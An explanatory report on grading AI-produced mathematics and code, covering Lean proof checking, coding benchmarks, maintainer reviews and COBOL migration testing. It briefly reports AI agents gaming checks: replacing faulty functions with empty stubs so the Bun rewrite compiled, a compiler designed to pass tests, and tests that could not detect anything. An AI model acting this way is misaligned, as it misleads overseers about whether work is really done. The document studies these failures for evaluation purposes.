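| Is the formal statement right? | Used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match |
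| Is the proof valid? | Ran Lean's own kernel, con-leche, a second verified checker called con-ron, and several checkers by third parties |

The first answer is unusually strong. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody had shaped it to fit the proof. The statement is also short: if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. A number theorist can compare that with a textbook in a minute, though checking the underlying definition of the zeta function takes longer.

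Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that by that evening all 175,187 files had compiled, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition. Two other checkers accepted the whole proof, Nanoda in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. Lean's own kernel was still running, but the community listed its check as successful the next day.

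Older versions of con-leche and con-ron couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Someone who recorded only "accepted" or "not accepted" would have counted this as evidence against the proof, though neither program had found a fault.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI helped write the proof. Outsiders don't have to take the results on trust, because Sutherland published the exported proof, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can check it with a program of their choice. The export contains only the proof, so any malicious code in the original files can't affect these checks.

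Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems, including the same claim for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. Con-leche compared all five theorems with their intended statements, and Sutherland reports that they matched.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and traces most of the difficulty to one estimate about sums over primes. The paper also reports a separate Lean check that the hypothesis follows if the estimate holds. A mathematician who wants to understand the proof can therefore concentrate on the estimate.

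### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most AI-written mathematics has been checked much less. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimated that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. At the day and a half of specialist time per proof in Abouzaid and colleagues' study, checking all 722 manuscripts would take one person more than four years, and some are many times longer than the proofs in that study.

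OpenAI said it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" but gave no figure. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. In November, Xena put the share of papers with at least some Lean code at around 45%. DeMillo and Lipton give the number as 162 papers, which would be 22% of the manuscripts or 44% of the result groups. The second percentage is close to the earlier ones, so the 162 are probably result groups, not papers.

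The Lean code in a paper's folder may not check the paper's main claim. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code didn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though Xena had no reason to expect the comparison to turn up failures.

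A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts within a day of their release. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Xena still counted three retractions a month later.

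That makes 17 known faults in 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but the true rate could be much higher, because specialists had read few of the papers closely. OpenAI warned in its release notes that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The model also failed on more than 3,600 problems. If OpenAI's screening had wrongly passed 1% of those failures, about 36 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would be wrong.

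A proof is more likely to fail if it depends on other new results. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. A grader should therefore start with the papers that others depend on.

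### Searching for counterexamples

When a paper has no formal proof, an AI model can still look for evidence that its theorems are false. MathArena asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a site where mathematicians post work before peer review, and to search for explicit counterexamples. The team then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Tim Gehrunger, who worked on the study, gives the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026):

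| Worst problem in the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: simple to repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: the wording is wrong but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason for the improvement is that authors had begun to run AI checks and fix the errors they found before posting. Over a quarter of papers in the later period acknowledged AI use. But if AI also wrote more of the recent papers, their errors may be harder for a model to spot, which could explain part of the apparent improvement.

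Chance could also explain some of the fall in major errors, because the later rate is based on two papers and the true figure could be about 5%. The rise in papers without any counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is too large to be due to chance. To test the other two explanations, an evaluator could have experts read a random sample of the papers in which the model found nothing. The experts should find few errors in the recent papers if authors are fixing their mistakes, but more than the model's results suggest if the errors have only become harder for models to detect.

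A confirmed counterexample disproves a claim, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the claim is true. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but gives 41² when *n* is 40. Before November 2026, according to Pagel, mathematicians had numerically checked the first 12 trillion cases of the Riemann hypothesis, but it remained unproved because the next case could have been an exception.

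Searching for counterexamples also tests only whether the theorem is true. A true theorem has no counterexamples, so a grader who relies on the search will pass it even if its proof is broken. Some theorems assert that an object exists, and no single example can refute those.

Reading the proof for errors checks more of it, but has the same weakness when the reader finds nothing. Suppose half of a set of proofs are faulty, and a reviewer finds the fault in 70% of those and never raises a false alarm. Of the proofs in which the reviewer finds no fault, 23% will still be faulty. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, including one in a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the study didn't measure how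 many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

### Does a proof need a human reader?

Evaluators may be wasting expert time by grading informal proofs when Lean can check formal ones. Miranda (2026) makes this case in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* against QEDBench, which used 1,000 hours of human grading. Miranda argues that people use AI judges because they can't audit a long argument line by line, but Lean can do this for any formal proof without relying on another model's opinion. A judge then only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

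This is good advice for anyone setting up a new test on problems that are easy to state formally. It is less useful for existing work. More than half of OpenAI's papers came without Lean code, and someone has to read those or pay for a translation into Lean. Lean also cannot award partial credit. Miranda concedes that AI agents mostly fail to write formal statements that cover everything they should, so experts would have to write or check the statements too.

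DeMillo and Lipton come close to the opposite conclusion. In their view, a machine-made proof that nobody can read doesn't function as a proof. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing it. DeMillo and Lipton now describe OpenAI's release as industrial pollution, because people need a great deal of attention to absorb papers that take almost no effort to produce.

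They agree with Miranda that people have to judge the formal statement. They are less convincing on whether to trust the checkers. They list the AI's reasoning among the things a reader has to trust, but the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the AI arrived at it. They are right that a checker relies on other software and on hardware, any of which could fail. But for the Riemann proof to be invalid, programs written by different people in different languages, two of them proved sound, would all have had to fail on the same proof.

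DeMillo and Lipton's best argument is that mathematicians read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and a bare "verified" teaches them none. Pagel thinks the proof's 17 million lines almost certainly contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where. An unread proof can still have some use. Pagel points out that many theorems from the past hundred years assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold without that assumption. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody systematically goes back to delete the condition, and that the interesting mathematics in such results was valid anyway. The methods were indeed valid already, but someone who needs one of the conclusions can now rely on it.

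Miranda's approach checks whether a particular system has proved a particular statement, which is usually what an evaluator comparing AI models on open problems wants to know. DeMillo and Lipton ask what people have learnt from the proof and whether it deserves their attention, which matters more to a journal editor or a teacher. They suggest that the developer choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and answer questions from the floor. Like STOC's videos, this tests a person's understanding as well as the proof.

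*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that the 1979 paper was right about acceptance being social but wrong about where the social process would end up. The Riemann check fits that description. Dozens of people took part, but they spent their time on the statement, the software and the comparison between them, and left the 17 million lines to the machines. Kallel and El Louadi warn that as automation improves, more depends on the final human judgement about what the formal statement means, and there is less independent evidence to show when that judgement is wrong. It is therefore worth having two specialists separately read a new formal statement and write down what it says in ordinary words before anyone compares their versions with the original question.

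## Grading large codebases

A computer can check a formal proof in full because someone has stated exactly what the proof must show. Very few large programs come with such a statement, so evaluators mostly test programs on examples. A test of a payroll program might enter an employee who works 45 hours at $20 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, and expect gross pay of $950.

If a payroll program prints the expected $950 in an overtime test, it handles that case and probably others like it, but it may still get overtime on a public holiday wrong. The change that fixed overtime may also have broken the pension report, and nobody will notice unless another test covers it. No test of pay can show whether the company's programmers can read the code, whether it follows the company's coding rules, or whether adding a tax band next year will take an hour or a week.

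Security flaws are easy to miss for the same reason. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran current models on SusVibes, a security test built from real projects. Leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks.

Tests that an AI agent writes for its own work deserve particular suspicion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Only one fix in nine included a speed test. In most of the fixes that projects adopted, the added tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix did anything.

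### When the tests are wrong

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. Programmers call a proposed change a *patch*, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to *merge* it into the project. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks from 12 projects. An AI agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before the fix, and its patch succeeds if it passes every test chosen for that task. According to Kadam, the leading system passed 97% of the tasks by September 2026.

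Whoever wrote the original fix usually wrote the tests too, so the tests can require details of that fix that the task description leaves out. Suppose the task is to print an error when an employee has no tax code. A test that checks for "Missing tax code" will fail a program that prints "No tax code found".

In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the two counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

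Some test faults make correct code fail, such as requiring one particular implementation or checking for something missing from the task description. Others let incorrect code pass because the tests barely cover the requested feature. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents chose it for only 4.1%, so an AI-only audit would have missed many of the tests that are too easy.

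The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, but others may come from incomplete work or from a model that memorized the original fix. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after giving up on SWE-bench Verified, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

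### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can reject a patch that passes good tests. They also consider whether the patch fits the project's conventions, design and architecture, according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). In March 2026, METR measured how much this affects scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR told them that the patches had passed automatic tests and asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write proper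 ones.

The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. This matters because programmers seem to hold AI code to a higher standard. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept a human's new tests without further explanation if the automatic checks passed, while 61.5% said the same of AI-written tests. The survey measured intentions, so the difference in real decisions could be larger or smaller.

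To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They were reviewing old issues without the project's usual automatic checks, and some of their objections were matters of taste. They rated the human patches 90% complete on average, so most of the rejected ones probably needed only minor further work.

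METR scaled the results by dividing them by this human baseline of 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the scaled score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores stay the same because all the human patches pass the tests. On average, merge rates were 35 percentage points below test scores before scaling and 24 points below after scaling. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but produced a mergeable patch on only about 23%, or 33% after scaling.

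The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the scaled score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even with a baseline of 54%, a gap would remain, though it would be smaller.

Many rejections were about code quality, but maintainers also found patches that passed the tests yet broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue.

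The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that these models couldn't write mergeable code. It also found weak evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference fell to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

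An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, used larger tasks and got a worse result:

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
| Average size of the human change | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Reviewers | METR's own staff, not blind | Four maintainers, blind |
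| Human baseline | None | 68% |
| Passed the tests | 38% | About 58% |
| Mergeable | None of the 15 reviewed | About 23%, or 33% after scaling |

Only four of the 15 patches reviewed in 2025 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that fixing such a patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original maintainers had needed for the whole task. So the agent's work was useful, though not ready to merge.

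The worse result doesn't prove that larger changes are harder to merge. The 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a fault, and the 2026 maintainers did not. The result also comes from only four patches. Even if half of all patches that passed the tests were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time.

### Grading without running the code

Tests need a working copy of everything the program depends on, which can take days to set up for an old or unusual project. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) replaces tests with a marking scheme, which an AI agent writes for each task after exploring the code. An AI judge then reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or not.

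The criteria cover four areas: whether the patch changes only what it needs to, does what the task asks, avoids cheating and collateral damage such as weakened tests, and should work when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

When Raghavendra and colleagues used these scores to choose one of 16 patches by the model Qwen3-Coder for each task, the chosen patch passed the real tests on 54.2% of tasks. A random choice would have passed on 39.6% and a perfect one on 65.6%. Patches chosen using tests that an AI agent had written passed on 49.0%.

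Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested whether such a score can also serve as a grade. They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. A typical marking scheme cost 25 cents to generate and half a cent per patch to apply. When one patch for a task passed the tests and another failed, the passing patch scored higher 83% of the time on average, counting ties as half.

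These scores are good enough to help rank systems but too unreliable for deciding on a single patch. Patches that passed the tests averaged 0.84 and those that failed averaged 0.51, but 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. The projects' own human fixes averaged only 0.81, and 9% of them scored below 0.5. Generating a new grading scheme for the same task changed a patch's score by 0.11 on average, so an evaluator comparing two systems should use the same schemes for both.

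Both studies checked their scores mainly against tests, yet METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed. When Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored poorly, they found that 54% of the failed criteria were useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause of a bug or an unusual case. But GPT-5 decided which criteria were useful. Before using such scores in place of maintainers, an evaluator should compare them with maintainers' blind decisions.

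### House rules

Projects also have rules that no general marking scheme would contain. Django, a framework for building websites, requires an issue number in the commit message, the note that accompanies each change, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to turn the written rules of 12 projects into 823 small checking programs, together called SWE-CC. One checks whether the first line of a commit message exceeds 71 characters.

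Since an AI model wrote the checkers, two software professionals independently examined 150 of them. They agreed on 94% of their verdicts (kappa 0.72) and accepted 87% of the checkers. If the sample is representative, about 100 of all 823 checkers may be faulty.

Dang and colleagues then tested four models from 2026, each in two agent programs. The agents broke 43% of the rules that applied to their work. In otherwise successful runs, just over half of the violations were in how the agent worked, such as submitting a change without running the tests. A grader who saw only the finished code would have missed these violations. When agents had to find the rules themselves, they tried to look them up in only 29% of runs. Giving them the rules in a single file raised compliance by about 9 percentage points.

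In these figures, an overlong message counts as much as a missing test. It would help to know how often accepted human contributions break the same rules, since maintainers may tolerate minor violations from people too. Automatic checks of this kind are still cheap for a company to run, and they leave its reviewers more time for design.

### How FrontierCode combines the checks

FrontierCode, which the coding-agent company Cognition launched in June 2026, combines tests, rule checks and judgements of quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and decided what they would require before merging code.

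| Requirement | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests, which an AI model can adapt to harmless differences such as function names |
| Nothing else breaks | The project's own build, test and formatting commands |
| The agent's tests are useful | They must fail on the old code |
| The change stays within scope | Limits on which files and how many lines may change |
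| The code is readable and fits the project | An AI judge applies the maintainer's criteria |

The third check would catch the empty tests that *Merged, Not Measured* found. The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any blocker scores 0, so good style can't make up for a serious fault. Otherwise, the patch's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

One task is to write a function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The result looks the same on screen, so an ordinary test would pass it. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split in two. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker.

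To test a marking scheme, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one and checks that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scheme gives them clearly different scores. Evaluators in other fields could use all three steps.

When FrontierCode launched, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These results are newer than METR's and suggest that writing code to a maintainer's standard was still difficult in mid-2026, although Cognition selected the tasks for difficulty. METR's baseline is also a reason not to treat 100% as the human standard, because one maintainer may reject code over a problem that another considers minor. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version also gives 0 to agents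 that look up solutions online, and Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

### Programs written entirely by AI

A maintainer can review a 17-line patch in minutes. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a computer can run. Sixteen AI agents at Anthropic wrote it in two weeks for just under $20,000. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about eight weeks to read it, and neither Carlini nor the outside expert who reviewed it reports having read all of it.

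Three kinds of evidence took the place of a full reading:

| Evidence | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test suites for C compilers | A pass rate of 99% on most suites | Programs unlike those in the suites |
| Real programs | It could build Linux, the database SQLite and the game Doom | Whether it could replace an established compiler, since some other projects failed |
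| An expert's reading of parts of the code | A sound textbook design with some poor choices | Faults in the parts nobody read |

Building Linux is a demanding test, but a failure gives little idea of where the fault is. Carlini therefore compiled a random minority of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler. If the result didn't work, the new compiler had mishandled one of the files it compiled, and further rounds narrowed down which one.

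The compiler passed these tests but still had shortcomings. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with optimisation off. It also relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the agents' compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Several design choices looked to Lattner like attempts to pass the tests, and the list of reported bugs seemed to confirm that the compiler would do worse on other programs. An evaluator can measure how much worse by keeping some tests hidden from the agents. If a compiler passes 99% of the tests the agents could see but only 85% of similar hidden ones, the first figure is a poor guide to how well it will work for other users.

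A larger project followed in May. Anthropic owns Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which has 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. The change added over a million lines, which would take one person about 20 months to read.

Bun already had tests containing a million checks, written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and the new version. At least two AI reviewers also examined each change and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught some serious memory errors in code that had compiled cleanly. Sumner mostly monitored the process and read some of the output for problems. At one stage, the agents were making code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, so he changed the instructions to stop this.

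The AI reviewers were also Claude, so they may have missed the same kinds of mistakes as the agents that wrote the code. The old tests are therefore stronger evidence. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost of the rewrite at $165,000 and considers it essential to have an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code well, but many companies have neither.

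As with contracts, experts can judge the general quality of the work by reading a small random sample, but serious faults can easily fall outside it. Bun's old version had 1,448 files. If experts read the translations of 100 files chosen at random and found no serious fault, about 40 of the translated files could still contain one. The remaining hours are better spent on code that handles passwords, payments or deletion, and on any lines that the tests never run, which standard software can list.

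## Grading code for legacy systems

A company replacing a forty-year-old payroll system rarely has a test suite like Bun's, and the people who wrote the system may have retired. But the company still has the old program, which most ways of grading a translation depend on.

### Old systems and the people who know them

A *legacy stack* is an old program and everything it needs to run. A payroll stack might consist of a dozen COBOL programs on a mainframe, the type of large computer that many banks and governments use. Job scripts start the programs in order, and each program reads files that an earlier one wrote. *Copybooks*, pieces of code that many programs share, define the layout of those files. The database may be as old as the programs, and some files hold numbers in formats that modern languages don't use. Because the programs share files and copybooks, a change to one program can break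 another that nobody was looking at.

For *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office asked 24 federal agencies which old systems they most needed to modernise, and they listed 69. Eight of the 11 most urgent use outdated languages. The two Treasury systems among them are 59 and 51 years old and use COBOL and assembly language. The total amount of legacy technology in the federal government is unknown. In the private sector, online banking, airline ticketing and pension payments often depend on decades-old code, according to Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025).

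Worldwide totals are less reliable. The IBM paper *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of over 200 billion lines of COBOL in use, while *CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of over 800 billion.

Most evidence about the number of specialists is indirect. GAO reports that agencies have trouble finding people who know COBOL and may have to pay them a premium. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) invited three experienced developers from their own network to judge AI-written code.

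Knowing the language isn't enough to judge a change, because real programs are long and tangled. *Spec2COBOLRot* (Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher, 2026) measured 14 payroll programs from a working system and found a median length of 4,660 lines. The longest program had 1,678 GO TO statements and 28,387 lines, nearly as many lines as the payroll program imagined earlier. Each GO TO jumps to another part of the code, so nobody can follow the program by reading from top to bottom.

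### The old program as the specification

After decades of patches, the documentation may no longer describe what a program does. Suppose the manual says that overtime starts after 40 hours, but the program has paid it after 39 since 1994. Staff now expect that pay, and the budget allows for it. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) calls such behaviour "broken-as-usual", meaning that it doesn't meet the original definition but has become part of the product over time.

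A team at American Express recommends reproducing the old behaviour first and improving the code afterwards. If a translation also corrects old mistakes, a grader who finds a difference can't easily tell a correction from a new fault. But a translation that matches the old program is only compatible with it, not necessarily correct. Someone who knows the pay rules still has to decide which old mistakes to keep, and the evaluator should record those decisions separately from the grade.

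### Running both programs on the same inputs

*Differential testing* means running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing what they produce. For the payroll system, it could work like this:

1. Save a month's real inputs and everything else that affects the result, including the database before the run, the date and any replies from other systems. Replace names and account numbers, but leave the amounts alone, because changing them could hide a rounding fault.
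2. Run the old program, restore the database to its starting state, and run the new program.
3. Compare the payslips, the payment files and every stored record that either program changed. Two identical payslips can hide a serious fault if the new program didn't save the year's running tax total.
4. Explain every difference. The cause may be the new code, the test equipment or a harmless change of format.
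5. Measure which parts of the old program never ran, then find or invent inputs that reach them.

The fifth step matters because ordinary months don't run all of the program's code. Eleven months of correct payslips provide no evidence about the code that closes the tax year in December. A random sample of payslips can also miss rare cases, such as an unusual pension that only five of 50,000 employees have. Running the entire payroll takes little more computer time and includes all of these employees.

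Companies can't always test with real records, and American Express didn't use customer data. The study above used six search methods to look for invented inputs that would reach new branches, the paths a program can take at each decision. When the searches stalled, an AI agent made the same changes to the COBOL and Java programs to force blocked sections to run. On a 4,114-line program, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches, and the Java version matched the COBOL in all 166 tests. Forcing a section to run can show that both versions handle it the same way, but it doesn't show that any real input would reach that section.

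American Express then tried a different way of finding test inputs, on a program of 33,429 lines. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) describes 849 tests that covered 78.1% of the program's branches. The first 50 tests covered 47.8%, and the last 449 added only about ten percentage points. The final comparison took 12 minutes, and the COBOL and Java versions matched on every test.

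Getting to that point required 69 lasting repairs, 61 to the Java and eight to the test equipment. A grader who didn't check the cause of each difference would have blamed the translation for some faults it didn't have.

### An eight-cent error

A payroll program that Espinasse and colleagues generated contains a calculation that experts recognised as typical of legacy code. In ordinary notation, it is:

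hourly rate = monthly salary / monthly hours

overtime pay = overtime hours × hourly rate × 1.25

The program keeps the hourly rate in a field with two decimal places. Unless the programmer asks for rounding, COBOL cuts off any further digits when it stores a result. If an employee earns 1,000.00 for 150 hours, the exact hourly rate is 6.666…, but the program stores 6.66. For ten hours of overtime, the employee is paid 10 × 6.66 × 1.25 = 83.25.

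A translation can use the same two formulas and pay a different amount. In this table, every version cuts the final payment to two decimals:

| Version | Hourly rate | Overtime pay | Extra cost over 50,000 such payslips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old COBOL | 6.66 | 83.25 | – |
| New code keeps full precision | 6.666… | 83.33 | 4,000 |
| New code rounds the rate to the nearest cent | 6.67 | 83.37 | 6,000 |

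A reviewer who reads only the new code would probably pass the full-precision version, because its formulas follow the pay rules and its answer is closer to the exact one. The only evidence of a fault is in the old program, where the hourly rate may be declared in a copybook or thousands of lines away from the calculation. The reviewer would also have to notice that the calculation doesn't specify rounding.

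Tests can miss the difference too. With a salary of 1,500.00, the hourly rate is exactly 10.00 and all three versions pay 125.00. They also agree for anyone who worked no overtime. A month of real payslips would almost certainly expose the difference, but a tester who invents a few employees with round salaries may miss it.

### Faults that matching tests miss

To find out how much their 849 tests could detect, Ferenczi and colleagues planted 450 faults in the finished Java program, one at a time. The tests caught 214 of them, or 47.6%. Some faults were in code that no test ran, but many others went undetected even when a test ran the faulty line:

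| Planted fault | Faults that a test reached | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted instruction to write a record | 43 | 43 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Changed comparison | 43 | 22 |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 13 |
| Wrong sign on a stored number | 37 | 6 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0 |

The payroll error belongs in the last row. The tests detected none of the 35 faults of this kind, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true detection rate at about 8%. The tests did badly here because they were meant to reach new branches, and almost any amount will take the program down a branch. Ferenczi and colleagues examined 32 undetected faults and found that 26 would have shown up only with inputs that none of the relevant tests contained. The other six didn't change the program's behaviour.

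The comparison also excluded runs that ended in an error, and for some files it checked only that the program wrote a record, not what the record contained. The old program ran under GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, rather than on a mainframe. Mainframes usually sort letters before digits, while most other computers do the opposite, so a report could come out in a different order after the move, and the comparison might not reveal it.

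Evaluators can catch more faults by choosing amounts that test the arithmetic. Useful values include salaries that don't divide evenly, negative amounts, the largest number a field can hold, and values exactly on a threshold. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives an example in which a tax rate of 24% applies to incomes up to and including 191,950. A translation that replaces "at most" with "less than" charges 32% on an income of exactly 191,950, adding 15,356 to the tax. Tests with incomes of 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000 wouldn't reveal the mistake.

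The evaluator can then plant some faults, including the payroll error, and count how many the tests find. This count is a better measure of the tests than the number of tests that passed.

### Proofs, automatic checks and AI judges

A proof that two programs always give the same result would remove the need to choose test inputs, but it is only as reliable as its model of COBOL. Blain's tool, Ironproof, translates COBOL into Python and uses a solver to look for any input that would make the two versions give different results. It could analyse 782 of 2,345 programs and proved 606 of those equivalent to their translations.

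However, Ironproof treats numbers as exact fractions and doesn't account for the digits COBOL cuts off when it stores them. In the payroll example, it would treat the hourly rate as exactly 6.666… in both versions, so it could certify the faulty translation. Blain, whose company makes the tool, reports a test of an earlier version on programs from independent sources. Of the 49 "proved" programs that could run under GnuCOBOL, 24 gave a different result from the one in the proof. In two public collections of business applications, the tool could also model only one of 712 paragraphs, the named blocks that make up a COBOL program.

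IBM grades its COBOL-to-Java translator one paragraph at a time. Froimovich and colleagues explain that a whole program would rarely be right because errors add up across it, as they do across a long proof. Grading paragraphs separately shows where the faults are, but it can miss faults in how the paragraphs work together.

Simple programs check that the translated Java reads and writes the same variables as the original COBOL and makes the same calls to databases and other services. An AI judge also marks each translation from 1 to 7, partly according to how much work it would take to fix. In an example with three planted faults, the judge gave a 5, meaning the translation needed only minimal work. It found only one of the faults and reported a problem that didn't exist. The simple checks found the other two faults.

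This is a single example from 2025, and a newer judge might do better. But the two methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. IBM also tests its judge on sets of three translations of decreasing quality, to see whether its marks decrease in the same order. Once someone has prepared the sets, the test needs no further expert grading.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study, describes a related method for checking two modules from a company's business system. It lists the old code's instructions for storing data and carrying out functions, then maps each one to the new version. The list is good for finding omissions, which AI judges often overlook, but it wouldn't reveal the payroll error, because nothing is missing from that translation.

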